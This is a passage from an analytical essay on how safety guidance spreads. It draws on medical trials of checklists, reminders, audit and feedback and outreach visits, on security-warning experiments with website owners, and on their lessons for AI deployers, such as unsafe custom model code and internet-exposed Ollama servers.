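People who copy a practice also tend to start with what is easiest to see. A hospital can copy a five-step list more easily than a network of colleagues who compare infection rates, or a rule that lets nurses interrupt surgeons. If Dixon-Woods and colleagues are right about Michigan, the list was not enough by itself.

### Whether drift does harm

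Most practices change after their launch. Researchers have traditionally considered this drift harmful, because each departure from the tested version is likely to lose some of the benefit. *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) argues that this view treats the version in the original trial as the best there will ever be. Patients, staff and equipment change, so a practice that stays the same may gradually fit its setting less well. The paper recommends that organizations keep adjusting a practice and use data on results to decide which changes to keep.

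An organization that changes a safety practice needs data to tell whether the change did harm, and for many practices it cannot collect enough on its own. The median Ontario hospital performed about 650 operations in three months, which at a death rate of 0.7% means four or five deaths. If the hospital dropped the checklist's sign out step and six patients died in the next quarter, it could not tell whether the change was to blame. By contrast, three catheter infections in one month would be an obvious warning to an intensive care unit that had had none for six months. Hospitals therefore have more reason to keep closely to the tested version of a surgical checklist than to a fixed routine for catheters, unless they can pool their results with others.

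Hospitals can adapt a checklist and still follow it faithfully. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* describes two teaching hospitals that redesigned and relaunched their checklist. Staff then completed more of the items and followed the checklist more closely, and an early analysis suggested fewer serious complications. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Leape likewise recommended that hospitals adapt the checklist to local conditions and train whole teams. He preferred that the government fund this local work rather than issue a mandate.

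Someone chose to redesign the checklist, and the hospitals measured what followed. The changes observers usually see in operating rooms are less deliberate. Nothing suggests that anyone in Auckland decided the sign out was unnecessary. Teams more likely skipped it because the operation was over and people had started to leave.

It is normal for only part of a program to survive. In *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (2012), Shannon Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues reviewed 125 studies of whether health programs last and found that organizations more often kept part of a program than all of it, even when they had started with the whole program. The studies defined and measured survival differently, so they do not yield one dependable rate. A survey asking hospitals whether they still used the surgical checklist would count the original Auckland hospital as a success, although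 staff there skipped the last of its three parts in 78 of the 100 operations that Hannam and colleagues watched.

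## Trials of ways to spread medical guidance

Nobody tested how much each part of the Michigan infection program contributed, but hundreds of randomized trials elsewhere have tested ways to get health professionals to follow guidance, including many similar measures. Most of these help, but only a little. A typical one raises the share of patients who get the recommended care by three to eleven percentage points, which can leave more than half of patients without it.

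### How a trial measures a channel

Suppose a guideline recommends a yearly eye examination for patients with diabetes. Researchers recruit 40 clinics and choose 20 at random for a visit from a pharmacist who explains the guideline. The other 20 carry on as usual. A year later, the researchers check medical records to see what share of patients with diabetes in each group had the examination. Because the clinics were chosen at random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the visits.

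Researchers usually assign whole clinics or doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who has learned about a guideline cannot forget it for every second patient. This makes the results less precise. Patients at one clinic tend to get similar care, so 50 patients from the same clinic reveal less than 50 from different clinics. The *design effect* measures the loss:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × correlation within clinics

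With 50 patients at each of the 40 clinics and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The trial's 2,000 patients then provide about as much information as 580 unrelated ones. Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, found this error in 18 of 113 studies of computer reminders that had assigned groups rather than patients.

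The groups may also differ at the start. If the visited clinics go from 40% to 52% and the others go from 44% to 50%, the visited clinics improve by 12 points and the others by six. The better estimate of the effect is therefore six points, rather than the two-point gap at the end. Several of the reviews below adjust for starting differences this way.

Kwan and colleagues found that a median of 39.4% of patients in the comparison groups received the recommended care, and that reminders produced an average absolute improvement of 5.8 percentage points. Out of 1,000 patients, 394 would receive the care without reminders and 452 with them. A software company could truthfully advertise this as a 15% improvement, since 58 is 15% of 394, but 548 patients would still not receive the recommended care.

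Some trials give the comparison group as much attention as the group being tested. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian trial involving 79 groups of general practitioners. Some groups received visits about antibiotics for respiratory infections, while the others received a similar program about unsuitable drugs for older patients. Any effect of simply having a visitor should therefore appear in both programs. The share of infections for which doctors prescribed antibiotics fell by 2.8 percentage points more among those who received the visits about antibiotics.

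### Documents, meetings, visits and trusted colleagues

Many of the main reviews come from Cochrane, whose systematic reviews search for every relevant study and judge its quality by fixed criteria. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020) found that printed guidelines and articles, the cheapest channel, probably improve practice slightly, and that computerized versions may do no better than paper. Any improvement comes from telling doctors something they did not know. A trial normally counts every doctor on the mailing list, including those who did not read the material, so its result depends on both how many doctors the guidance reaches and how many of them adopt it. Model cards and Australia's AI guidance are also documents, and the medical evidence suggests that they can have a small effect on their own.

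A meeting gets an hour of the doctor's attention and gives the doctor a chance to ask questions. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) found larger effects when attendance was good, the behaviour was simple and the participants got something to take home. Shorter meetings also did better, and lectures seemed to do better than interactive sessions. The result for lectures is surprising and may not be real, because it mostly comes from comparing trials that also differed in other ways. The few trials that compared the two formats directly were too weak to show which works better.

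Outreach visits, or academic detailing, copy drug companies, whose representatives visit doctors one at a time. The visitor asks what the doctor knows and believes, then adapts the message to the answers. In Nepal, health workers' adherence to guidelines on childhood diarrhoea rose by 48.5 points after trained visitors met with each of them once a month for four months, for less than half an hour each time. In Boston, a program that included one session with an expert on opioids raised guideline-based care by 29.1 points. But the program also included a nurse who helped monitor prescriptions, and it did not reduce early refills, one of its aims.

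Local opinion leaders are colleagues whom other professionals already trust. Researchers usually find them by asking staff whom they go to for advice, then ask them to promote the guideline through informal conversations, small classes or visits. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* (2019) reports good results but finds that most studies barely described what the leaders did, so a hospital that wants to copy the method cannot tell which of their activities mattered.

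### Audit and feedback

Audit and feedback gives doctors a measure of how often they follow a guideline. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* explains that health professionals have a limited ability to judge their own performance. If a doctor thinks nearly all her patients with diabetes have had their eyes examined, she has no reason to change until a report shows that only 55% have. According to *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*, people act on such a gap if they are both motivated and able to close it. Feedback should therefore help most when doctors don't know they are falling short, and less when they lack the ability or incentive to improve.

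Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 trials to find which features went with larger effects. Feedback did better when it covered the individual doctor rather than the team, compared the doctor with top performers or a benchmark, and included an action plan. It also did better when a respected colleague who already knew the doctor took part, and when the doctor could discuss the figures instead of only reading them. In the example, a colleague would discuss the figures with the doctor, show her that the best clinics examine 90% of patients, and help her arrange to book the examination at every annual check-up.

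Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers had no clear benefit. One likely reason is that many doctors learn they are above average and see no need to improve further. Doctors who started lower improved more, since a doctor at 55% has more room to improve than one at 88%.

Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they are less reliable than the basic result that feedback works. For example, the previous version of the review, from 2012, linked repeated feedback to larger effects, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, but Ivers and colleagues found smaller effects with repetition. Doctors may tire of reports, or researchers may repeat feedback for habits they expect to be hard to change, and comparing different trials cannot separate these explanations. A few trials tested different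 designs directly, and they support comparing doctors with their peers and pointing out which problems matter most.

The estimated benefit of feedback has also shrunk. The median improvement was seven percentage points in Cochrane's 2003 review, 4.3 in 2012 and 2.7 in the latest. Feedback has not necessarily become less effective. The latest review counted results for every practice each trial targeted, 558 in all from 177 studies, and this change in method may explain part of the decline. Comparison groups may also have improved as reminders and quality programs became common.

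Medical feedback usually goes to the professional or the team. Public naming, as in PIRG's toy tests, also informs customers and competitors, so the medical trials provide little evidence about its effect.

### Computer reminders and defaults

A computer reminder appears while the doctor is writing a prescription or note, so it can help someone who knows the guideline but forgets it. Across the 122 trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, documentation improved by 7.1 percentage points, test ordering by 6.8, vaccination by 5.9 and prescribing by 4.4. In the most successful quarter of trials, the improvement ranged from 10 to 62 points. Effects tended to be larger in trials with child patients and in trials where care was poor at the start, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation.

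Doctors often ignore the software. Healthcare Economist quotes a 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues in which average uptake was 34.2%, though only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported it. One cause is alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many unhelpful alerts. Only 17 of Kwan and colleagues' 122 trials took it into account. A reminder may also address the wrong problem. Kwan and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to give a very sick patient a powerful antibiotic. A pop-up about approved uses will not help much, because the doctor worries more about the patient getting worse than about overuse making antibiotics less effective for everyone.

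Two features were associated with larger effects. Systems that required doctors to give a reason for declining the advice did 4.8 points better than those that did not, and systems that could carry out the recommended action did 4.4 points better than those that could not. For example, a doctor who agrees that a patient needs a test can order it from the reminder instead of looking for the right form.

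A default removes even that step. If prescribing software opens with the recommended dose already selected, a doctor follows the guideline by leaving the setting alone, and only a doctor who disagrees has to do anything. The 4.4-point difference suggests that small amounts of effort matter, which is indirect evidence that defaults should help. But doctors in those trials still had to accept the advice, and the systems may have been better in other ways.

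Defaults suit choices that doctors make in software, such as a dose or the number of tablets, but not tasks such as examining a patient's eyes. They can also spread errors. If the default dose is too high for someone with kidney disease, a hurried doctor may leave it unchanged, whereas a doctor filling in an empty box would have had to think about the dose.

### Typical effects and why they do not form a ranking

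*Educational outreach visits*, a 2007 Cochrane review, is still a common reference for these visits, though Rome and colleagues cover newer studies of prescribing. The table includes both.

| Channel | Studies | Typical improvement, in points | Middle half of results | Certainty | Search ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 84, of which 32 randomized | 4 | 1 to 9 | Moderate | 2019 |
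| Educational meetings | 215 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13 | Moderate | 2016 |
| Outreach visits, *Educational outreach visits* (2007) | 69 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | No grade given | 2007 |
| Outreach visits, Rome and colleagues | 118, of which 36 in the estimate | 4.0 | 0.3 to 11.3 | No grade given | 2022 |
| Local opinion leaders | 24 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 | Moderate | 2018 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | Moderate | 2020 |
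| Computer reminders | 108 | 5.8 (mean) | Top quarter: 10 to 62 | No grade given | 2019 |

The typical improvement is the median, except for reminders. Certainty is the reviewers' confidence in the estimate.

The order of the methods depends on which average is used, so these figures don't establish that opinion leaders are four times as effective as feedback. The mean improvement was 6.2 points for audit and feedback, which puts it above reminders, and 6.8 for educational meetings. A mean gives more influence to trials with very large effects, and the mean for feedback also gives more weight to larger trials.

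The trials also used different comparison groups. The figure of 10.8 for opinion leaders combines trials that compared them with no program and trials that compared them with other programs. Opinion leaders on their own beat no program by about nine points, but they beat another single program by nearly 14. The second figure is probably larger because it comes from different trials, with different doctors and guidelines, not because the other programs made care worse.

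The gain from feedback also depends on the starting level of care, because a clinic that already treats 90% of patients correctly can improve by at most ten points. Ivers and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.47, meaning that feedback multiplied the odds of recommended care by that amount. At a clinic where 40% of patients get that care, the odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.47 gives odds of 0.98, or 49% of patients, a gain of more than nine points. At a clinic that starts at 90%, the same calculation gives 93%, a gain of three points.

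Some behaviours are also much easier to change than others. The programs in Nepal and Norway both used personal visits, but the effect in Nepal was 17 times as large. The Norwegian doctors had to stop doing something, often while facing a patient who expected a prescription. Cochrane's review of meetings likewise found that attempts to increase a behaviour tended to do better than attempts to reduce one.

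Trials that test two channels on the same guideline avoid most of these problems, but they are rare. *Educational outreach visits* includes eight trials that compared visits with another method, usually audit and feedback. Visits did slightly better.

Even a reliable ranking of effects would leave out cost. Suppose a health agency has $100,000 and can either send leaflets to 10,000 clinics at $10 each or visit 200 clinics at $500 each. If each clinic has 100 patients who need the recommended care, the median effects in the table imply that leaflets would lead to 40,000 more patients being treated correctly, and visits to 1,120 more. Visits make more sense when there are few clinics to reach, or when the recommended care is too complicated to explain in a leaflet.

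Patients' health also improves much less than medical practice does. In 30 of the reminder trials, the share of patients who reached a goal such as a safe blood pressure rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Even an effective treatment can produce a gain this small. If a treatment prevents one stroke for every 20 patients who receive it, getting it to 58 more patients in 1,000 prevents about three strokes, or 0.3 percentage points.

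### Combined and tailored programs

Squires, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions*, examined 25 systematic reviews and found no compelling evidence that programs with several parts work better than programs with one at getting doctors to follow guidelines. Combined programs might be expected to work better because doctors may ignore a guideline for several reasons at once. Two of the reviews tested statistically whether programs with more parts had larger effects, and neither found a relationship. Of eight reviews that compared the two kinds of program directly, four favoured combined programs and four had mixed or negative results.

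Squires and colleagues count a review of computer reminders among the evidence in favour of single programs, but it does not support that conclusion. The review found a median improvement of 5.7 points for reminders compared with usual care, and 1.9 points for reminders plus other measures compared with those other measures alone. The second figure is only the improvement that reminders added. If the other measures had already improved care by five points, the combination would improve it by 6.9, more than reminders alone.

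Later reviews are more favourable to combining strategies. Ivers and colleagues found that feedback had larger effects when more measures accompanied it, and Cochrane's review of meetings suggests that using several strategies might help. When researchers added opinion leaders to an existing program, care improved by a median of 7.1 points, although the middle half of results ran from a 1.4-point decline to a 19-point gain.

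Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting the parts of a program without asking what each one does. A leaflet and a lecture both supply information, so a doctor who has had one may gain little from the other. Feedback and a reminder are more likely to complement each other, because feedback shows the doctor that there is a problem and a reminder helps at the moment of decision. But even a sensible combination may work no better than one of its parts. *The use of external change agents to promote quality improvement* describes a trial in 15 American clinics to reduce prescriptions of drugs that interact. All the clinics got computer alerts, and seven also got group visits. Such prescriptions fell by about 15% in relative terms, but the visits did not make the alerts more effective.

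In a *tailored* program, the organizers find out what prevents people from following the guideline and choose methods that address those obstacles. For example, nurses with no time to read a long guideline might get a one-page summary. Cochrane's *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice* (2026), which found 79 trials, concludes that tailoring probably leads to small improvements over programs without it. Researchers identified obstacles and matched methods to them in many different ways, so the review could not establish which approach to tailoring works best. A small benefit is plausible because people can correctly identify an obstacle without having an effective way to remove it. If nurses lack time because the clinic is short of staff, a summary will help only a little.

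### What carries over to AI deployers

The medical trials are better evidence about how these channels work than about how large their effects would be for AI. Doctors have similar training, often know one another and can lose their licence for serious failures. A hospital can find its opinion leaders by asking whom staff consult, but a clinic manager, a toy maker and a recruiter who all deploy AI have no such colleague in common. People who build AI systems seldom need a licence. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) lists AI's lack of formal accreditation and history of minimal public oversight among the reasons medicine is an imperfect model. Trade associations might fill part of this gap, since clinic managers may at least trust one another.

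Medical guidelines also tend to last longer than a trial. The opinion leader studies followed professionals for a median of 12 months, while Australia replaced its AI safety standard after 13 months. An AI product could also change during a trial that long, leaving researchers unsure which version their results described. Berman and colleagues see this as a real difficulty but not a reason to give up on experiments. They point out that researchers in schools also have to cope with changing policies, teacher strikes and pupils who switch classes partway through a study.

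The lack of outcome data is a more basic problem. A medical record shows whether a patient had an eye examination, but a clinic may have no record of how many patients described an emergency to its AI booking assistant and got an appointment for next week. Without that record, nobody can give the clinic feedback on how often this happens. There may also be no agreed standard to compare the figure with, since much AI guidance has little evidence behind it.

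The software company behind the assistant could solve part of the problem. If it serves 500 clinics, it could send the same 20 test messages to every clinic's assistant each month and count how many emergencies each one handles correctly. It could then tell a clinic whose assistant got 12 right that the best assistants got 19, and show it which instructions those assistants used and how to copy them. This would be audit and feedback with several of the features that seem to help in medicine. The company could also make the best instructions the default, which would reach clinics that never open their reports. It might hesitate to do either because the results would reveal weaknesses in its product.

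### What evaluations of responsible AI tools have measured

Many organizations have made tools to help AI developers behave responsibly, including checklists, workshop guides, model card templates and software that tests for bias. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 of these tools. They distinguish *usability*, meaning how easily people can use a tool, from *effectiveness*, meaning whether using it causes the change its makers want. In medicine, this is the difference between whether doctors can understand a leaflet and whether it changes what they prescribe.

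Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. The most common methods were workshops, follow-up surveys and worked examples. In three publications, the developers reported their own experience of using the tool. A bias-testing tool can do well in such an evaluation without making any product fairer. Making a tool easier to use may even work against its purpose if it is meant to make people stop and think. According to one publication, an automated tool saves time but may leave users with less understanding because they explore less.

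Many evaluations also left out the user's workplace. A typical participant worked alone with a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. In one study, participants acted as a team's decision-maker, with a notebook of analysis in place of colleagues. In a company, an engineer who finds bias may have to persuade a manager to delay a product.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The most common complaints included a lack of accountability, badly aligned incentives and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. A tool that works well for one person in a laboratory may fail in a company with these problems, and a usability test would not reveal that failure.

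Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from a list of 243, so their counts do not describe the whole field. They collected the tools in late 2022 and looked only at public documents, so they would have missed any results that companies did not publish. But the shortage of experiments seems to have continued, since Deng and colleagues' broader 2026 review found only two controlled ones.

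A trial of AI guidance would have to be large to detect an effect of the size common in medicine. In the 2025 Australian survey, 34% of organizations reported regular, rigorous testing of their AI. Suppose a new guide would raise this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of deployers needed in each group is:

7.84 × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,010

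A government or a large software company could recruit 2,000 deployers, but few academic researchers could. A trial would probably need fewer deployers if it sent the same test messages to every deployer's system and compared the scores. A score provides more information than a yes or no and, unlike a survey answer about testing, would show whether the systems had become safer.

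## Security warnings to people who run vulnerable systems

Computer security researchers have already run trials as large as the ones AI guidance would need. They can find a flaw in thousands of websites, warn a random selection of the owners and check from outside whether each site still has the flaw. Website owners resemble AI deployers. In both cases a fix exists, but the people who have to apply it are scattered, hard to identify and free to ignore a stranger's advice. In most of the trials, warnings raised the share of owners who fixed the problem by between 2 and 13 percentage points. A German trial in which the warnings could mention fines had a much larger effect.

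### Warnings by email

An early test of security warnings followed the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read secrets from servers' memory. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet for still-vulnerable machines. They excluded more than half, including small embedded devices, because the owners probably couldn't update them. They emailed a random half of the people responsible for the remaining machines and wrote to the other half nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. This measure was lenient, since someone responsible for a hundred machines counted as a success after fixing one.

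In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned thousands of organizations about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. Writing directly to a network's registered contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best. Even so, most contacts did nothing, those who acted often fixed only some of their machines, and a second message did not help.

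*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) compared four ways to warn the owners of 44,790 vulnerable websites. Nearly all the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and needed only an update. The other 925 were among the ten thousand most popular sites and had a flaw in their scripts that the owners probably did not know about. The researchers split each kind of site at random into five groups. They sent warnings about four of the groups, using a different method for each, and followed up with two reminders over the next month.

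| Who received the warning | Old WordPress, fixed | Script flaw, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| General addresses at the site, such as "info" or "webmaster" | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The domain's registered contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Security response teams, mostly national ones | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

For WordPress, even the most effective way of sending warnings raised the share of sites fixed by only about three percentage points compared with sending none. Warnings about script flaws raised it by about ten points on average, because hardly anyone fixed these flaws without a warning. Part of that increase was due to chance, because nine sites that shared a faulty component from an outside supplier became safe on the same day, and none of them happened to be in the group that got no warning.

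*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial, which covered more than 24,000 sites and varied the message. As in the first trial, some sites ran an old version of WordPress. Others had accidentally made the history of their source code public, which can reveal passwords. After six weeks, 24% of the warned owners had hidden their code, compared with 13% of those who got no message. For WordPress, the figures were 16.5% and 14.2%. The researchers tried a digital signature, a logo and a friendlier tone, but no version did significantly better than all the others.

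### Undelivered, unread, untrusted and ignored

One version of the email in the second trial loaded its logo from the researchers' server, which recorded when someone opened the message. The email also linked to a detailed report on the flaw, and the researchers recorded who viewed it.

| Stage | Public source code | Old WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the researchers emailed | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Somebody opened the email | 490 | 642 |
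| Somebody also viewed the report | 129 | 96 |
| The site then fixed the flaw | 96 | 32 |

The counts after the first row are minimums, because some email programs do not load images.

Many warnings never arrived. Across the whole trial, every email bounced at about one site in seven. In the 2016 trial, every email bounced at half of the WordPress sites when the researchers used general addresses. Spam filters probably stopped many more. Among sites with public source code, somebody opened the email at only 10% of those that used Google's mail service, compared with 45% of those that used Microsoft's. The researchers could not distinguish a message in a spam folder from one that an owner saw and ignored, so some of the unopened emails may have reached the inbox. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts for thousands of owners as a challenge.

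Of those who opened the email, only 26% in the source code group and 15% in the WordPress group viewed the report. Distrust is one likely reason. In a follow-up survey, several owners said that an unexpected email with a link looked like a scam, and one "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Still, 24% of those who opened the email about source code but did not view the report fixed the problem, compared with 13% of owners who received no warning. Putting all the details in the email spares the reader from having to trust a link.

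At the last stage, warnings fail because some people understand them but leave the flaw in place. Three-quarters of those who viewed the report on source code fixed the problem, but only a third of those who viewed the one on WordPress did. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 operators who had seen a WordPress report without acting on it, and 15 replied. Six thought a fix was unnecessary, in some cases because they planned to stop using WordPress. Three had never heard of the warning, although somebody had opened the report. Others were not responsible for the site's content or feared that an update would break its add-ons. These few replies include all four explanations for why guidance fails, one of which is that the owner may be right not to follow it.

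People who maintain their sites are more likely to act on a warning, and they are probably more likely to read one too. Among WordPress sites where somebody viewed the report, those that then fixed the flaw had last updated their content an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those that did not. The three-quarters of report readers who hid their code may therefore not be representative of all owners.

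Reaching site operators who have not reacted to a warning takes a lot of work. The researchers searched for phone numbers, postal addresses and other contacts for 970 sites that had not reacted, and contacted 364 of them by a randomly chosen method. This took about 60 hours and led to 19 fixes, which is more than three hours per fix. None of the 91 emails to addresses listed on the websites led anyone to view the report. Phone calls and letters did better, but the groups were too small to establish which method worked best.

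### Letters, lawyers and fines

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results from Germany. The researchers looked for websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses. A lower German court had ruled that leaving this setting off violated privacy rights. The researchers collected contact details by hand for 4,754 such sites and sent nothing to some of the owners, for comparison. The others got a letter or an email from a law group, a computer science group or a private citizen. The message described the problem as bad for privacy, as a breach of European data protection law, or as a breach that could lead to a fine.

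| Feature of the message | Version | Fixed after about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | 34% |
| | Letter | 44% |
| Sender | Computer science group | 39% |
| | Private citizen | 40% |
| | Law group | 45% |
| Argument | Privacy | 30% |
| | Breach of the law | 43% |
| | Breach of the law, with possible fines | 50% |
| No message | | 7% |

The share of owners who fixed the problem ranged from 18% for emails from computer scientists about privacy to 61% for letters from the law group that mentioned fines. After another month and a reminder, 57% of all warned owners had fixed it, compared with 9% of those who were not warned.

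This trial was easier than the earlier ones because the owners had a legal duty to act, the fix was simple, and the researchers ran a free tool that let owners check their own sites. The researchers had also collected the addresses by hand, so only 3.5% of the first emails and 5.8% of the first letters came back undelivered. Comparing this trial with the others cannot show how much each advantage helped. But the researchers assigned the arguments at random, so the 20-point difference between the messages about privacy and those about fines must come from what the messages said.

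Trust in the sender mattered less than the survey answers in the earlier trial suggest. Owners rated the private citizen the least trustworthy sender, but they acted on the citizen's messages about as often as on the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues think some owners may have feared that a stranger who had gone to this much trouble was preparing a lawsuit.

By mistake, every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines. Among owners who had not yet acted, 45% of those whose first letter had also mentioned fines acted after the reminder, compared with 30% of those whose first letter had been about privacy. This comparison was not planned, and some people may have recognized the letterhead and not read the second letter. Still, the result does not support starting gently and adding pressure later.

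Letters cost more than emails. The researchers spent about €5,000 on postage, or roughly €17 for each additional owner who complied because the warning came by post. The improvement lasted, and seven months after the trial only 3.5% of the sites that had fixed the problem had it again. A website setting stays as it is until somebody changes it, unlike a surgical checklist, which the team has to carry out at every operation.

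In the survey after the trial, 59% of owners said they had already heard of the setting, but only 13% had known that it was off on their own site. Likewise, all 17 operators who answered a survey after the Heartbleed warnings already knew about the flaw, but some had missed the affected machines in their own scans. These people could have learned little from general guidance, but they learned something new from a warning about a particular machine, as doctors can from audit and feedback.

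### Advice and orders

The German researchers could mention fines but could not impose them, whereas the US government can give orders to its own agencies. In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a binding directive that required civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw on a public list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with a deadline for each. Private companies can read the same list, but most of them are not required to follow it.

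Federal agencies and companies differ in ways that could affect how quickly they fix the listed flaws, so comparing their speeds would not be enough to measure the effect of the order. Agencies answer to one government that can check their work, and they generally have technical staff, while a small company may never have heard of the list. Agencies might have been faster or slower than companies even without the order. A fairer comparison would follow both groups before and after a flaw joins the list, alongside similar flaws that never join. If agencies then speed up more than companies do, the order is the likely reason. Even this result would apply mainly to organizations with an IT department and oversight, which many AI deployers lack.

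Internet providers have tried a more direct kind of compulsion called quarantine, which restricts a vulnerable customer's connection until the customer fixes the problem. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied quarantine in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, and according to Maass and colleagues, it worked better than email. The pressure may not be the only reason, because a customer whose connection stops working can hardly overlook the message. A company that sells access to an AI model could similarly restrict a deployer's access when it finds that the deployer's product is unsafe. This would both get the deployer's attention and give it a reason to act.

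Pressure can also make people do too much. Maass and colleagues point to copyright law, where websites that fear liability have blocked lawful material. In their trial, 36% of the owners who fixed the privacy problem did so by removing Google Analytics altogether. They may have lost little, since a fifth of the owners surveyed had not known that their site used it.

### Changing the software instead of warning its users

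The unwarned sites in the 2016 trial provide some evidence for automatic updates as an alternative to warnings. Within about a month, 23% of the unwarned WordPress sites became safe, compared with 2% of the unwarned sites with script flaws. WordPress had already published the necessary updates and has been able to install updates automatically since 2013, whereas nobody had prepared a fix for the script flaws. The 21-point difference is larger than the effect of any warning in the trial. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of site differed in popularity and some of the WordPress sites had closed or switched to other software. Automatic updates may also help explain why warnings about WordPress achieved so little, since the sites that still needed a warning were often unmaintained.

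A supplier can sometimes fix thousands of sites at once. WordPress.com, a hosting service, had put Google Analytics on every site in its free plan with the privacy setting off, and the sites' owners could not change this. After one owner who had received a warning contacted the company, it corrected the setting for all of these sites. Maass and colleagues found about 165,000 German sites with the setting missing or wrong, and most would presumably have complied from the start if Google had turned it on by default.

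Defaults can also spread harm, as they can in prescribing software. Heartbleed was a flaw in a feature that ordinary websites did not need but that a widely used program turned on by default.

### AI models that come with their own code

Many AI models are files of numbers that standard software can load. Others have an unusual design and come with extra code from whoever uploaded them, which runs on the user's computer when the model loads. If that code is malicious or carelessly written, it can put everything on the computer at risk. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this extra code on five model-sharing platforms. On Hugging Face, only 1.7% of repositories, the folders that hold a model's files, contained it, but that was 36,697 repositories. Users created 4,898 of these in April 2025 alone.

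Hugging Face automatically scans every upload and displays warnings. PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm they trust the source, and OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions before accepting them. None of the five platforms fully isolates the code from the rest of the user's computer.

Weak code was present on all of the platforms. One automated checker flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, though most of its findings were minor. Another, which found more serious problems, flagged 4.6%. These weaknesses are mostly signs of careless programming, and a separate search for the signatures of malicious software found little clear evidence of attacks.

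Siddiq and colleagues conclude that technical defences alone are not enough to change how developers behave. That is plausible, but their results do not prove that scanning and warnings failed. Several of Hugging Face's scanners mainly look for malicious content inside stored model files, whereas the researchers looked for weaknesses in the code that comes with those files. The researchers ran some of the same scanners, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading. The study also compares platforms at one point in time, so it cannot show how much unsafe code there would have been without the protections.

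Safer file formats solve part of the problem. Developers often store models in Python's "pickle" format, which can run hidden code when somebody opens the file. Newer formats such as Safetensors avoid this risk. Siddiq and colleagues describe adoption of these formats as low, and suggest that inconvenience, habit and a lack of incentives are to blame. But a model with an unusual design would still need custom code, even in a safer format.

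Hugging Face's loading software does not run that code unless the user turns on a setting. This is a reasonably safe default, but some models will not load with the setting off. Model cards often include example code for loading the model, and Siddiq and colleagues found no warning beside the setting in these examples. Someone who copies the example can turn off the protection without thinking about it.

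The researchers also read about 600 online discussions of this setting and its equivalent on PyTorch Hub. Some developers thought turning it on only allowed the software to read a description of the model, and others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model. Keeping the setting off by default does little to protect people who turn it on without knowing what it does. Developers who did understand the risk sometimes refused to use the setting and edited the model's files by hand to avoid it.

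### AI servers open to the internet

A deployer can also run a model on its own machine instead of paying for access to someone else's, and Ollama is a popular program for this. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a measurement study from September, describes Ollama's design as putting ease of use first. One command installs the program, and it has no built-in way to check who is using it.

That is a reasonable choice as long as only the owner's computer can reach the server. It becomes dangerous when somebody makes the server reachable from the internet, perhaps to use it from another office, without adding a login. Anyone who finds the server can then use the models at the owner's expense, and may be able to delete them. Amazon and DigitalOcean offer one-click ways to set up Ollama and a web interface on a rented machine. These save time, but they also let people run a server without learning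 how to protect it.

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports one exposed Ollama server among equipment at the edge of home and business networks, such as routers. This count is a poor guide to the total number of exposed servers, because people don't normally run AI models on such equipment. The paper advises operators to keep their servers private or put them behind a login. The advice is sound, but the operators who most need it are unlikely to read a paper on internet measurement.

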